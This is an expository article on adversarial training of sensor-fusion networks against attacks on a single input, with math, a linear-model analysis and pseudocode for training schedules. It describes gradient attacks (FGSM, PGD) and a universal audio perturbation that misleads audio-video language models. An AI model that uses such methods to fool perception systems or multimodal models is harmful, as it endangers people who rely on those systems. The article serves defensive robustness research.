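# Adversarial training of multi-input fusion networks against attacks on a single input source

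## Fusion networks, single-source attacks and adversarial training

A fusion network is a neural network that combines several streams of input into one prediction. Self-driving cars use fusion networks to find vehicles and pedestrians from camera images and laser scans. Other fusion networks recognise speech from sound and video, or answer written questions about a film clip and its soundtrack. Each stream is a *source*, also called a modality or channel. An attacker who tampers with a single source can often make the whole network fail. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries*, found this even when the network had two other sources that were clean. *Adversarial training*, the usual defence, trains the network on inputs that an attack algorithm has altered to make it fail.

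### Early, middle and late fusion

Suppose a car with a camera and a lidar is approaching a parked van. The camera produces a grid of pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value. The lidar emits infrared laser pulses and turns their reflections into a point cloud, which is a list of 3D points. The network should use both inputs to draw a correctly labeled box around the van. Its designers can combine the inputs at three places in the network.

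*Early fusion* joins the raw data. The designers know how the two sensors are positioned relative to each other, so they can project each lidar point onto the image and give that pixel a depth value alongside its colours. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Sensor Fusion Models*, built an early-fusion detector from YOLOv4, a common object-detection network. Lidar points are sparse, so they filled each gap with the depth of the nearest measured point and added a channel recording the distance to that point. The van then enters the network as part of one image with five values per pixel.

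In *middle fusion* each source first passes through its own *branch*, a part of the network that turns raw data into features, long lists of numbers that encode things like edges and surfaces. The *fusion layers* then join the features and compute the output. The middle-fusion detector in *Optimal Sensor Data Fusion Architecture for Object Detection in Adverse Weather Conditions* (2018) keeps camera and lidar apart for three blocks of layers and processes them together from the fourth block on. With sources $x_1,\dots,x_k$, branches $g_1,\dots,g_k$ and fusion layers $h$, such a network has the form

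$$f(x) = h\big(g_1(x_1),\, g_2(x_2),\, \dots,\, g_k(x_k)\big).$$

*Late fusion* runs a complete detector on each sensor and merges only the results. The camera detector draws a two-dimensional box around the van, and the lidar detector draws a three-dimensional one. *CLOCs* (2020), a late-fusion system, projects the three-dimensional box into the image, where two correct detections of the same van overlap heavily. A small trained network then combines such candidates into a final result.

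Early fusion needs precise calibration and a good deal of computing power, according to *SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), a review of 48 studies of attacks on vehicle perception. Late fusion is modular, since engineers can train each detector on its own sensor's data. But once a detector has output its boxes, the system has little chance of recovering evidence that the detector missed, as the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) stresses. The terms are not always used in the same way. Wang and colleagues call their detector "late fusion", but it joins features from two branches, which makes it middle fusion in the sense used here.

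### The hope that sources will cover for one another

Designers expect two benefits from fusion, and Kim and Ghosh (2019), in *On Single Source Robustness in Deep Fusion Models*, state both. One is accuracy. Mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another, can only grow as sources come in:

$$I(Y; X_1,\dots,X_k) \ge I(Y; X_i) \quad \text{for every } i,$$

where $Y$ is the thing to predict. The camera contributes colour, the lidar depth. This benefit is easy to find in practice. The standard measure for detectors is average precision, which gives the share of a detector's boxes that are correct, averaged over all levels of how many of the real objects it finds; *mean* average precision (mAP) averages this again over the object classes. On clean data from Waymo's driving dataset, Wang and colleagues measured an mAP of 0.361 for their early-fusion detector and 0.350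 for the one that joins features, against 0.322 with the camera alone and 0.238 with the lidar alone.

The other expected benefit is robustness, which depends on the sources sharing some information. For example, both the image and the point cloud show that there is an object ahead. If the camera fails at night, the lidar still carries this shared information, and a physical attack on one device need not affect the other. But ordinary training uses only intact inputs, so a network can learn to predict correctly while drawing the shared information almost entirely from one sensor.

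In *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) corrupted one sensor at a time in five camera-radar systems. They tried eight distortions of the image, mostly kinds of blur, and three of the radar data. Moderate camera distortions caused severe losses in performance even though the radar data were untouched, while the radar distortions did much less harm. None of these distortions used knowledge of the network's inner workings, so an attacker who can compute the most harmful change may do more damage. Only a small number of the vehicle studies that Khan and colleagues reviewed deal with sensor fusion, and most test attacks on the camera, lidar or radar in isolation.

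### Perturbations and their budgets

An adversarial perturbation $\delta$ is a change to an input that an attacker computes to make a network fail, which here means producing a high *loss*. The loss measures how far the network's output is from the correct one, and training minimizes it. The *perturbation budget* limits the size of the change. Most researchers measure this size by the maximum norm, $\|\delta\|_\infty$, which is the largest change to any single number in the input.

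In a *single-source attack* on source $i$, the attacker looks for the perturbation within the budget $\epsilon_i$ that raises the loss $L$ the most, while the other sources stay clean:

$$\delta^{(i)} = \arg\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon_i} L\big(f(x_1,\dots,x_i+\delta,\dots,x_k),\, y\big).$$

Here $y$ is the correct output. Yang and colleagues average the resulting loss over the data and compare it with the loss on clean inputs; the difference shows how sensitive the network is to the worst that can happen to source $i$. In an *all-source attack* the attacker perturbs everything and chooses the perturbations together:

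$$(\delta_1,\dots,\delta_k) = \arg\max_{\|\delta_j\| \le \epsilon_j \text{ for all } j} L\big(f(x_1+\delta_1,\dots,x_k+\delta_k),\, y\big).$$

With the same budgets, the all-source attack is at least as damaging as any single-source attack, because the attacker can set all perturbations but one to zero. It also leaves no clean source, whereas under a single-source attack the network still receives correct information that a good enough network could use.

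Wang and colleagues add a mask to these formulas to confine the perturbation to part of the input. Without a mask, the attacker can alter every pixel, as someone with access to the digital image could. A mask that allows changes only inside the boxes around cars is closer to a physical attack, such as putting a sticker on a car.

Budgets for different sources have different units, which limits what anyone can conclude from comparing them. Yang and colleagues let their attacker change video frames by up to 8/256 of the brightness range, spectrograms of the sound by 0.8, and text by one replaced word per sentence. In Wang and colleagues' training attacks, the limits were 2 intensity levels for colour changes and 0.3 metres for shifts of lidar points. They use separate symbols for the two budgets because the perturbations are "not directly comparable". If a detector loses more under the camera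 attack than under the lidar attack, the cause may be a weak camera branch or a large camera budget, and a different pair of budgets could reverse the order. Even two budgets for sound may not be comparable, since changing a spectrogram by 0.8 is not equivalent to changing a raw waveform by 0.8.

### How an attacker computes a perturbation

Attackers use the gradient to decide how to change an input, because an input with a million numbers has too many possible changes within the budget to try them all. For each number in the input, the gradient gives the rate at which the loss rises as that number rises. Attackers compute it as in ordinary training, but with respect to the input instead of the network's weights (its adjustable parameters).

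The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) needs one such computation. The attacker runs the network on the clean inputs, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the source under attack, keeps only the sign of each entry, and moves every number in that source by the full budget in the direction of its sign:

$$\delta = \epsilon_i \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_{x_i} L(f(x), y)\big).$$

If the loss were a linear function of the input, this would be the best possible attack under the maximum norm, because each number would affect the loss independently and would have moved as far as the norm allows. Real loss functions are nonlinear, so one large step can overshoot.

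Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps. The attacker starts from a random point within the budget, computes the gradient there, moves every number by a small step $\alpha$ in the direction of the sign, and pulls back any number that has left the permitted range. Then the attacker computes a new gradient at the new point and repeats the procedure. In the notation of Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Training*, a survey of the field, adapted to a single source:

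$$x_i^{(t+1)} = \operatorname{Proj}\Big(x_i^{(t)} + \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_{x_i} L(f(x_1,\dots,x_i^{(t)},\dots,x_k), y)\big)\Big).$$

If a pixel has brightness 0.50 and the budget is 0.03, FGSM changes it to 0.53 or 0.47 in one step. PGD with steps of 0.01 might start at 0.49 and increase the brightness to 0.52, then decrease it if changes to other pixels have reversed the gradient's sign. PGD would clip a step to 0.54 back to 0.53, the edge of the budget. Yang and colleagues used ten PGD steps.

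In a fusion network, the clean sources also pass through the network at every step of the attack, so the resulting perturbation is fitted to what those sources contain in that particular example. Both methods require access to the network's weights. Neither can be applied directly to text, because a word cannot change by 0.01, so attacks on text replace words instead.

### A recent attack through sound alone

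Hussain, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *SOUNDBREAK*, applied this kind of attack to large models that take audio, video and a written question. Their attacker controls only the audio. The perturbation is a ten-second sound, repeated for longer clips. It starts as a recording of ringing bells, which the attacker adjusts by gradient steps over many training clips and brings back within the budget after each step. The same sound has to work on every clip, so this attacker has less freedom than the one defined above, who can use a different perturbation for each example.

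Hussain and colleagues mainly attacked VideoLLaMA2, and tested it mainly on AVQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday videos. They report the *attack success rate*, the share of originally correct answers that become wrong under attack. They tried six objectives for the perturbation. Pushing the output of the audio branch away from its clean value reached 89.1 percent, and all six objectives together reached 96.0 percent. Accuracy fell from 95.6 to 3.9 percent. The perturbation evidently did more than remove information. Many AVQA questions need the sound, so deleting the audio would also lower accuracy, but random guessing on a multiple-choice test should do better than 3.9 percent. Attention, the mechanism by which these models weight the parts of their input, may partly explain the result. Under the combined attack, the average attention score on audio rose from 9.0 to 29.2,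 while the score on video fell from 15.5 to 13.3. Raising attention on audio was one of the six objectives.

The combined attack is loud, with distortion that carries about four times the energy of the original sound. Among the attacks whose distortion stays below the level of the signal, the best reached 56.2 percent. The perturbation's success also depends on the kind of sound used to optimise it. The one optimised on AVQA flipped only 13.8 percent of correct answers about musical performances, but 59.5 percent of correct descriptions of home videos. A perturbation optimised on music clips reached 89.1 percent on the musical performances, so music itself offers no protection.

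Attacks on two other models, Qwen 2.5 Omni and Qwen 3 Omni, had success rates of only 5.1 and 4.4 percent, but this may reflect the limited effort behind the attacks more than the models' robustness. Hussain and colleagues attacked these models with a weaker objective, which only lowers the probability of the right answer. The same objective had a success rate of just 10.3 percent on VideoLLaMA2 in that comparison, but 93.2 percent in a longer run with more data. In the conference version of July 2026, they added a fourth model and simulated the acoustics of a room, and the attacks remained effective.

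### Adversarial training as a game of two optimisations

Hussain and colleagues list adversarial training among the defences they did not try. Its usual mathematical form, which Zhao and colleagues give for a single input, puts one optimisation inside another:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\delta \in \mathcal{B}} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big) \Big].$$

The symbol $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $\mathcal{B}$ for the set of permitted perturbations, and $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over the training data. The inner maximisation is the attack, with the weights held fixed. The outer minimisation is ordinary training, with the perturbation held fixed. In practice the two alternate. The training program draws a batch of examples, runs FGSM or PGD against the current network, computes the loss on the perturbed examples and changes the weights to lower it. The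 old perturbations were computed against the previous weights, so the program computes new ones for the next batch. These repeated attacks require a lot of computation, and Wang and colleagues, among others, train with a one-step attack from a random start, which requires less.

Adversarial training only approximates the inner maximum. FGSM and PGD find a harmful perturbation, but not necessarily the worst one, so training lowers a lower bound on the worst-case loss. A network can do well against the attack it was trained on and still fail against a stronger one, so researchers often test with PGD even when they trained with a faster attack.

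The budget alone determines the set $\mathcal{B}$ for a network with one input, but with several inputs the set also depends on which of them the attacker may perturb. It can contain changes to only the camera image, only the lidar points, any one source the attacker chooses, or all sources at once. Each version gives a different inner maximum, so the outer minimisation produces different weights.

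## What the training minimises: the worst single source or all sources at once

Adversarial training of a fusion network can minimise at least four different quantities: the loss under attack on one fixed source, the average of such losses over the sources, the largest of them, or the loss under an attack on all sources at once. The largest single-source loss is the one that matters if the network must withstand an attack on any one source. In a model that Kim and Ghosh studied, which is small enough to solve on paper, training on all-source attacks can leave the network much more vulnerable to an attack on one source than it needs to be, even though all-source attacks include every single-source attack as a special case.

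### Four objectives

Let $R_i$ be the network's average loss under a single-source attack on source $i$ with budget $\epsilon_i$.

*Per-branch training* minimises $R_i$ for one source that the engineer chooses in advance. Wang and colleagues train some of their detectors this way, with attacks on the camera image only or on the lidar points only. $R_i$ does not depend on attacks on the other sources, so the training does not control how the network performs under them.

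The average objective is $\frac{1}{k}\sum_i R_i$. Yang and colleagues attack each source of a training example in turn, then add up the resulting losses and the loss on the clean example. Apart from the clean term and a constant factor, this sum is the average objective. Its drawback is that the average can be low even when the loss for one source is high. For example, losses of 0.1, 0.1 and 1.0 have the same average as three losses of 0.4.

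*Worst-source training* minimises the largest loss, $\max_i R_i$, which corresponds to an attacker who picks one source for the whole dataset. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, consider an attacker who chooses again for every input. They study networks with a single input and several kinds of perturbation, such as noise and rotations, but the definition also works for sources if the maximum over $i$ is taken inside the average. Suppose attacks on the camera cause a loss of 1 in one scene and 0 in another, while attacks on the lidar do the reverse. An attacker who must use the same sensor in both scenes achieves an average loss of 0.5, while one who can switch achieves 1.

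*Joint training* minimises $R_{\text{all}}$, the average loss under an attack on all sources at once. Wang and colleagues use it as their alternative to per-branch training. *Vulnerability-Aware Robust Multimodal Adversarial Training* (2025) starts from the same objective for any number of sources.

### What a low all-source loss guarantees

For given budgets, the four quantities always stand in the same order:

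$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_i R_i \;\le\; \max_i R_i \;\le\; R_{\text{all}}.$$

The loss against an attacker who switches sources from input to input lies between the last two. The right-hand inequality holds because an all-source attacker can always choose to change only one source. If joint training brings $R_{\text{all}}$ down to 0.2, no single-source attack within the same budgets can push the average loss above 0.2.

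This guarantee requires the budgets to be the same for joint and single-source attacks. If an engineer halves them for joint training, perhaps because the full all-source attack makes the task hopeless, the guarantee no longer covers single-source attacks at full strength. The guarantee also concerns the true maximum, which attack algorithms only approximate. *Towards Adversarial Attack on Vision-Language Pre-training Models* (Zhang, Yi and Sang, 2022) gives an example with ALBEF, a model that judges whether an image supports a sentence. Perturbing the image alone changed the model's answer from "entailment" to "contradiction". Perturbing the sentence as well, without coordinating the two changes, made the attack fail because the perturbations worked against each other.

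Such conflicts seem to be uncommon. In tests where ALBEF had to find the right caption for an image, one of Zhang and colleagues' attacks succeeded in 7.7 percent of cases when it changed only the text, 60.0 percent when it changed only the image, and 65.7 percent when it changed both. Still, a weak all-source attack during training can produce a reassuring value of $R_{\text{all}}$ that is not a valid bound.

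Even with a perfect attack and equal budgets, the bound may be loose. Suppose one network has an all-source loss of 1.0 and a worst single-source loss of 0.9, while another has 1.1 and 0.5. Joint training selects the first network because its all-source loss is lower, although the second is much better against an attacker who controls one source. Whether such choices arise in real training depends on how a network can distribute its reliance over the sources. Kim and Ghosh's linear model makes that distribution explicit.

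### A linear model with a shared component

The target $y$ in this model is a number built from three components:

$$y = \beta_1^\top z_1 + \beta_2^\top z_2 + \beta_3^\top z_3.$$

Source 1 contains $z_1$ and $z_3$, and source 2 contains $z_2$ and $z_3$. The components $z_1$ and $z_2$ are therefore private to one source each, like colour for a camera and depth for a lidar, while $z_3$ is shared, like the presence of an object. The vectors $\beta_1, \beta_2, \beta_3$ say how much each component matters. A linear fusion model reads both sources and computes

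$$f(x_1,x_2) = \big(w_1^\top z_1 + g_1^\top z_3\big) + \big(w_2^\top z_2 + g_2^\top z_3\big).$$

The shared component $z_3$ reaches the model through both sources, so the model has two weight vectors for it, $g_1$ and $g_2$. On clean data the prediction is perfect whenever $w_1=\beta_1$, $w_2=\beta_2$ and $g_1+g_2=\beta_3$. Because the last condition fixes only the sum, models that take $z_3$ entirely from source 1, entirely from source 2, or half from each are equally accurate on clean data. They differ when a source fails. If nearly all the shared weight is on source 2 and the prediction depends heavily on $z_3$, a fault in source 2 ruins the prediction, while a fault in source 1 barely changes it.

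Kim and Ghosh first consider random noise instead of an attack. Every number in the faulty source receives independent noise with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. The noise on $z_3$ in one source is independent of the noise on $z_3$ in the other, since dirt on a camera lens does not disturb the lidar. They require the model to stay perfect on clean data, which leaves the split of $\beta_3$ as the only choice. With noise in source 1, the prediction is wrong by $\beta_1^\top\varepsilon_1 + g_1^\top\varepsilon_3$, where $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_3$ are the noise on the two components. Variances of independent noise add, so the expected squared error is

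$$\sigma^2\big(\|\beta_1\|_2^2 + \|g_1\|_2^2\big).$$

Here $\|\cdot\|_2^2$ is the squared Euclidean norm, the sum of the squared entries. The error for source 2 has the same form. Kim and Ghosh call the larger of the two losses MAXSSN, for "maximum single source noise". Minimising it means choosing $g_1$, which also fixes $g_2=\beta_3-g_1$, to make the larger loss as small as possible.

Any part of $g_1$ that points away from $\beta_3$ must reappear in $g_2$ with the opposite sign, and it then adds to both losses without helping the prediction. The best $g_1$ is therefore a fraction $t$ of $\beta_3$, and $g_2$ is the remaining $1-t$. Write $a_1$, $a_2$ and $s$ for the squared norms of $\beta_1$, $\beta_2$ and $\beta_3$. In units of $\sigma^2$, the losses are

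$$a_1 + t^2 s \quad\text{and}\quad a_2 + (1-t)^2 s.$$

As $t$ grows from 0 to 1, the loss for source 1 rises and the loss for source 2 falls. If the two curves cross, the larger loss is smallest at the crossing. Setting them equal gives

$$t = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{a_2-a_1}{s}\right).$$

This is a valid fraction only if the difference between $a_1$ and $a_2$ is no larger than $s$. The solution therefore has three cases:

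- If $a_1 + s \le a_2$, source 2's private component matters so much that source 2 stays the weaker one whatever the split. The best model takes $z_3$ entirely from source 1, and the worst-source loss is $a_2$.
- If $a_2 + s \le a_1$, the roles are reversed, and the worst-source loss is $a_1$.
- Otherwise the best split makes the two losses equal, with more of the shared weight on the source whose private component matters less.

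Joint training in this setting adds noise to both sources at once. The errors from the two sources are independent, so the loss is the sum $a_1 + a_2 + t^2 s + (1-t)^2 s$. The private terms do not depend on $t$, and the rest is smallest at $t = \tfrac12$. Joint training therefore splits the shared weight evenly, however unequal the private components are. According to Kim and Ghosh, the standard least-squares solution on clean data (the one with the smallest weights) does the same. The average objective is half the sum, so it also gives an even split.

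As an example calculated here from the paper's formulas, let the squared norms be $a_1=1$, $a_2=4$ and $s=9$. The two sources' losses cross at $t=\tfrac12(1+\tfrac39)=\tfrac23$, so worst-source training puts two thirds of the shared weight on source 1. The loss is then $1+\tfrac49\cdot 9=5$ for source 1 and $4+\tfrac19\cdot 9=5$ for source 2. An even split gives losses of 3.25 and 6.25 for sources 1 and 2.

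| Training minimises | Share of the shared weight on source 1 | Loss, noise in source 1 | Loss, noise in source 2 | Loss, noise in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| loss for source 1 only | 0 | 1 | 13 | 14 |
| average over sources | 1/2 | 3.25 | 6.25 | 9.5 |
| worst source | 2/3 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| all sources at once | 1/2 | 3.25 | 6.25 | 9.5 |

The earlier inequality holds in every row, since the loss with noise in both sources is larger than either single-source loss. But the model with the lowest all-source loss has a worst single-source loss of 6.25, and a slightly higher all-source loss of 10 would have allowed a worst single-source loss of 5. Per-branch training on source 1 makes that source as robust as possible by moving all the shared weight to source 2, whose loss rises to 13.

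How much worse joint training does on the worst source depends on the imbalance between the private components. Kim and Ghosh prove that the gap in worst-source loss is at least $\tfrac14|a_2-a_1|$ when the curves cross and at least $\tfrac14 s$ when they do not. In the example, this lower bound is 0.75 and the actual gap is 1.25. If the private components matter equally, the even split is also best for the worst source.

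### From noise to attacks

Random noise partly cancels out, whereas an attacker chooses every change so that the damage adds up. In an appendix, Kim and Ghosh repeat the analysis for attacks. The target is now a class, $y=+1$ or $y=-1$, given by the sign of $\beta_1^\top z_1+\beta_2^\top z_2+\beta_3^\top z_3$. The model has the same form as before, and the sign of $f$ is its answer. The product $y\cdot f(x_1,x_2)$, called the margin, is positive when the answer is right. Training uses the logistic loss $\log(1+e^{-\text{margin}})$, which grows as the margin shrinks. Kim and Ghosh define ADVMAXSSN as the largest loss that an attacker can cause by perturbing one source:

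$$\max_i \; \max_{\eta_i \in \mathcal{S}_i} L\big(y,\, f(x_1,\dots,x_i+\eta_i,\dots,x_k)\big),$$

where $\mathcal{S}_i$ is the set of permitted perturbations of source $i$.

Under the maximum norm, the attacker may change each number in the source by up to $\varepsilon$. Changing a number that has weight $w$ lowers the margin by at most $\varepsilon|w|$, and because the model is linear, the attacker can achieve this for all numbers at once. FGSM thus finds the exact worst case here. An attack on source 1 lowers the margin by

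$$\varepsilon\big(\|\beta_1\|_1+\|g_1\|_1\big),$$

where $\|\cdot\|_1$ is the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values. Xie and Huo (2024), in *High-dimensional (Group) Adversarial Training in Linear Regression*, state the corresponding result for predicting a number: the worst attack adds the budget times the L1 norm of the weights to the absolute error.

The drop in the margin is the same for every input, so an attacker gains nothing by switching sources between inputs. Worst-source training has to minimise the larger of $\|\beta_1\|_1+\|g_1\|_1$ and $\|\beta_2\|_1+\|g_2\|_1$, again with $g_1+g_2=\beta_3$. If the private norms differ by more than $\|\beta_3\|_1$, the best model takes $z_3$ entirely from the source with the smaller private norm. Otherwise the best split makes both sums equal to $\tfrac12(\|\beta_1\|_1+\|\beta_2\|_1+\|\beta_3\|_1)$.

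Joint training minimises the sum of the two drops. Kim and Ghosh conclude that when the private norms differ by no more than the shared norm, joint training reaches the same worst-source loss as worst-source training. Ordinary adversarial training on all sources would then be enough, and the engineer would need only one attack per example instead of one per source.

### Does joint training suffice when the sources are balanced?

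Kim and Ghosh's own proof gives a reason to doubt the conclusion. The all-source loss depends on $\|g_1\|_1+\|g_2\|_1$. This sum equals $\|\beta_3\|_1$ for every split in which each entry of $g_1$ lies between zero and the matching entry of $\beta_3$. With noise, the even split was the unique optimum because the loss added squares, and $2^2+2^2$ is less than $4^2+0^2$. Here the loss adds absolute values, and $2+2$ equals $4+0$. The proof lists every such split as an optimum of both joint training and worst-source training. But a few lines earlier it derived the condition that, in worst-source training, attacks on the two sources must do equal damage, and most of these splits violate it.

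A small counterexample, derived here from the paper's model, shows the difference. Suppose the L1 norms are 1 for each private component and 4 for the shared one. The sources are then balanced, and the total is 6 however the shared weight is split between them. If each source carries half the shared weight, an attack on either source lowers the margin by $3\varepsilon$. If source 1 carries all of it, an attack on source 1 lowers the margin by $5\varepsilon$ and an attack on source 2 by only $\varepsilon$. For an input with a clean margin of 4 and a budget of $\varepsilon=1$, the model with the even split still answers correctly under any single-source attack, with a margin of 1. The model with the uneven split answers incorrectly when source 1 is attacked, with a margin of $-1$. Under the all-source attack both models have a margin of $-2$, so joint training does not favour either.

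In this model, every optimum of worst-source training is also an optimum of joint training, but not the other way round, so joint training may reach a good split or stop at a bad one. This is true whether or not the sources are balanced, so balance does not determine whether joint training suffices.

The split that training reaches depends on the initial weights. While corresponding entries of $g_1$ and $g_2$ have the same sign, the all-source loss has the same gradient with respect to both, so gradient descent changes them by equal amounts and preserves their difference. Training from very small initial weights therefore tends to end near an even split. Joint training that starts from a lopsided network, such as one already trained on clean data, will not correct the imbalance. An even split can also be the wrong one. With L1 norms of 1, 4 and 9, which satisfy the paper's condition for balance,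 an even split leaves the sources at 5.5 and 8.5, while giving source 1 two thirds would put both at 7.

The flat optimum occurs only for attacks bounded in the maximum norm. *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (2023) shows more generally that the damage to a linear model is proportional to the *dual norm* of its weights, which is the L1 norm for attacks bounded in the maximum norm and the Euclidean norm for attacks bounded in the Euclidean norm. Xie and Huo extend this rule to groups of inputs that each have a separate Euclidean budget, which fits a fusion model if each source is a group. The damage is then a weighted sum of the Euclidean norms of the groups' weights.

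For the earlier example with squared norms 1, 4 and 9 and equal budgets, joint training under these Euclidean attacks would minimise

$$\sqrt{1+9t^2}+\sqrt{4+9(1-t)^2}.$$

The minimum, again calculated here and not in either paper, is unique and lies at $t=\tfrac13$. The margin then drops by $1.41\varepsilon$ under an attack on source 1 and by $2.83\varepsilon$ under an attack on source 2. Worst-source training would choose $t=\tfrac23$ and limit both drops to $2.24\varepsilon$. Joint training puts most of the shared weight on source 2, which is already the more vulnerable one, because adding an entry to a long vector increases its length less than adding the same entry to a short one. With this norm, joint training moves away from the best result for the worst source, whereas with the maximum norm it only fails to guarantee that result.

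Wang and colleagues cite Kim and Ghosh for the claim that joint training produces robustness to single-source attacks, but don't mention the condition on balance. They note that the experiments behind the claim used only Gaussian noise. In their own experiments with attacks, joint training improved robustness only slightly. The linear model cannot explain that result by itself, but it gives no reason to expect a larger improvement.

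Worst-source training also covers some attacks on more than one source. An attacker might use 40 percent of the camera budget and 60 percent of the lidar budget on the same scene. In a linear model, the damage is then 40 percent of the full camera damage plus 60 percent of the full lidar damage, a weighted average that cannot exceed the larger of the two. Tramèr and Boneh prove the corresponding statement for linear classifiers and attackers who mix two kinds of noise. The all-source attack is stronger because it uses both budgets in full.

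### Which assumptions fail in deep networks

Kim and Ghosh could hold clean accuracy fixed because they knew which weights handled the shared component. In a deep network, nobody knows in advance which weights those are. Their training procedure for deep networks therefore mixes clean and corrupted batches. Perfect clean performance becomes one of two goals instead of a constraint, and they accept a small loss of accuracy on clean data.

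The linear model also takes $z_1$, $z_2$ and $z_3$ as fixed features. A deep network learns its features, so training can change what a branch extracts as well as how the fusion layers weight it. A branch might learn to suppress a perturbation before it reaches the fusion layers, and both single-source losses could then fall together without shifting weight between sources. Kim and Ghosh suggest this as one reason why a simpler procedure that leaves out the maximum did fairly well in their detector experiments.

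Another limitation of the linear analysis is that the model's weights are the same for every input, so it can protect against a faulty source only by relying on it less in advance. A deep network can compare the sources and lower the weight of the one that disagrees with the others. It can learn this from single-source attacks because the remaining sources are still correct, whereas all-source attacks leave no correct source for comparison. The linear analysis misses this advantage of training on single-source attacks, which applies at least when there are three or more sources and the correct ones outnumber the faulty one.

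The noise calculation assumes the same variance for both sources, which has no clear meaning when their units differ. Kim and Ghosh acknowledge this problem. The noise levels affect the resulting network even if, as they argue, the aim of balancing the sources does not depend on them. In the example with squared norms 1, 4 and 9, doubling the standard deviation of the noise in source 2 quadruples that source's loss for any given split. Source 2 then has the larger loss even with all the shared weight on source 1 (16 against 10), so the best share for source 1 rises from two thirds to the whole. The result of training for the worst source therefore depends on the budget chosen for each source.

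Both problems in the linear model are convex, so training cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. Deep networks lack this guarantee, and training on the maximum may not produce the lowest maximum. Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, compared average and maximum training on image classifiers under three kinds of perturbation, each bounded in a different norm. They counted an image as correctly classified only if the network withstood all the attacks. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, maximum training reached 42.1 percent and average training 34.9 percent. The average-trained network withstood perturbations bounded in the maximum norm on 65.2 percent of the images but those bounded in the L1 norm on only 39.2 percent, a weakness that an average can hide. On CIFAR10, a dataset of small photographs, average training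 did better, reaching 40.6 percent against 34.9 percent for maximum training.

Maini and colleagues attribute the inconsistency to training runs that end in poor local optima. Training against an attack that chooses the most harmful kind of perturbation at every step raised the results to 58.4 percent on MNIST and 47.0 percent on CIFAR10. This method does not carry over directly to input sources. The three kinds of perturbation in their study overlap, so an attack can build on earlier steps after switching kinds. Single-source perturbations of a camera and a lidar have only the zero perturbation in common, so an attacker who switched sensors would have to start again.

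A large network may also fit its training data so well that the choice of objective makes no difference on that data. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) describes this for groups of examples instead of sources. Once the average training loss is close to zero, so is the loss of the worst group, and minimising the worst group's loss instead of the average changes nothing. Some groups did poorly, but only on new data. Combining the worst-group objective with a stronger penalty on large weights, or with early stopping, raised worst-group accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points. If a fusion network can fit even its attacked training examples almost perfectly, average and worst-source training could likewise look the same during training and differ only in how well they protect each source on new inputs.

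## Scheduling attacks across sources: alternating, worst-source and simultaneous

A schedule is a rule for choosing which source to attack in each training batch. Attacking the sources in rotation approximately minimises the average single-source loss. A worst-source schedule attacks each source separately and trains only on the most harmful attack, which targets the worst single-source loss. In Kim and Ghosh's main experiment, on a car detector with a camera and a lidar, the worst-source schedule gave the most robust network and rotation came second. However, they tested random noise rather than attacks, and rotation did much worse with other kinds of fusion layer.

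### Three schedules in pseudocode

Kim and Ghosh use the same outer loop for all schedules. Corrupted and clean batches take turns, so that the network keeps its accuracy on clean data:

```
for step = 1, 2, 3, ...:
    draw a batch of examples (x_1, ..., x_k, y)
    if step is odd:
        loss = attacked loss from one of the schedules below
    else:
        loss = L(f(x_1, ..., x_k), y)          # clean batch
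    change the weights to lower the loss
```

The schedules differ only in the attacked loss. Where the pseudocode has an attack, such as PGD, Kim and Ghosh's experiments draw random noise.

```
ALTERNATING
    i = next source in the cycle 1, 2, ..., k
    d = attack on source i, with the other sources clean
    loss = L(f(x_1, ..., x_i + d, ..., x_k), y)

WORST-SOURCE
    for i = 1, ..., k:
        d_i = attack on source i, with the other sources clean
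        loss_i = L(f(x_1, ..., x_i + d_i, ..., x_k), y)
    loss = largest of loss_1, ..., loss_k

JOINT
    (d_1, ..., d_k) = attack on all sources together
    loss = L(f(x_1 + d_1, ..., x_k + d_k), y)
```

Worst-source training needs $k$ attacks for each attacked batch, and the other two schedules need one. The joint attack counts as one because a single backward pass yields the gradients for all sources. The attack then uses these gradients to perturb each source within its own budget.

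Alternating training approximates the average objective. A full cycle takes $2k$ steps, half of them clean. If the learning rate is small, the weights change little within a cycle, and the cycle has nearly the same effect as a step on

$$\tfrac{1}{2}L_{\text{clean}} + \tfrac{1}{2k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R_i.$$

In the alternating schedule, the clean loss therefore has $k$ times the weight of the loss for any one source. In the sum that Yang and colleagues minimise, the clean loss has the same weight as the loss for each source. With three sources, the clean loss has half of the total weight in the alternating schedule and a quarter in their sum.

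Worst-source training updates the weights using only the attack with the highest loss. Maini and colleagues justify this kind of update with Danskin's theorem, which states that the gradient of the maximum loss equals the gradient of the loss at that maximum. The theorem requires the true maximum, which PGD only approximates.

The number of examples that share one choice of source also matters. Kim and Ghosh's algorithm compares losses over a whole batch and attacks the same source in every example, whereas Tramèr and Boneh choose the worst perturbation separately for each input. The batch rule approximates $\max_i R_i$, the loss against an attacker who picks one source for the whole dataset, when batches are very large. With a batch size of one, it trains against an attacker who can choose a different source for each input.

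Alternating and worst-source training give different results in the linear model with squared norms 1, 4 and 9. The best split puts two thirds of the shared weight on source 1. At that split, shifting a little more weight to source 1 raises source 1's loss twice as fast as it lowers source 2's, so worst-source training can stay there only if it updates on attacks on source 2 twice as often as on attacks on source 1. Alternating training attacks both sources equally often and settles at an even split. Attacking source 2 in two out of every three attacked batches would also lead to the best split, but the engineer would have to know that ratio in advance.

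### Results on a car detector

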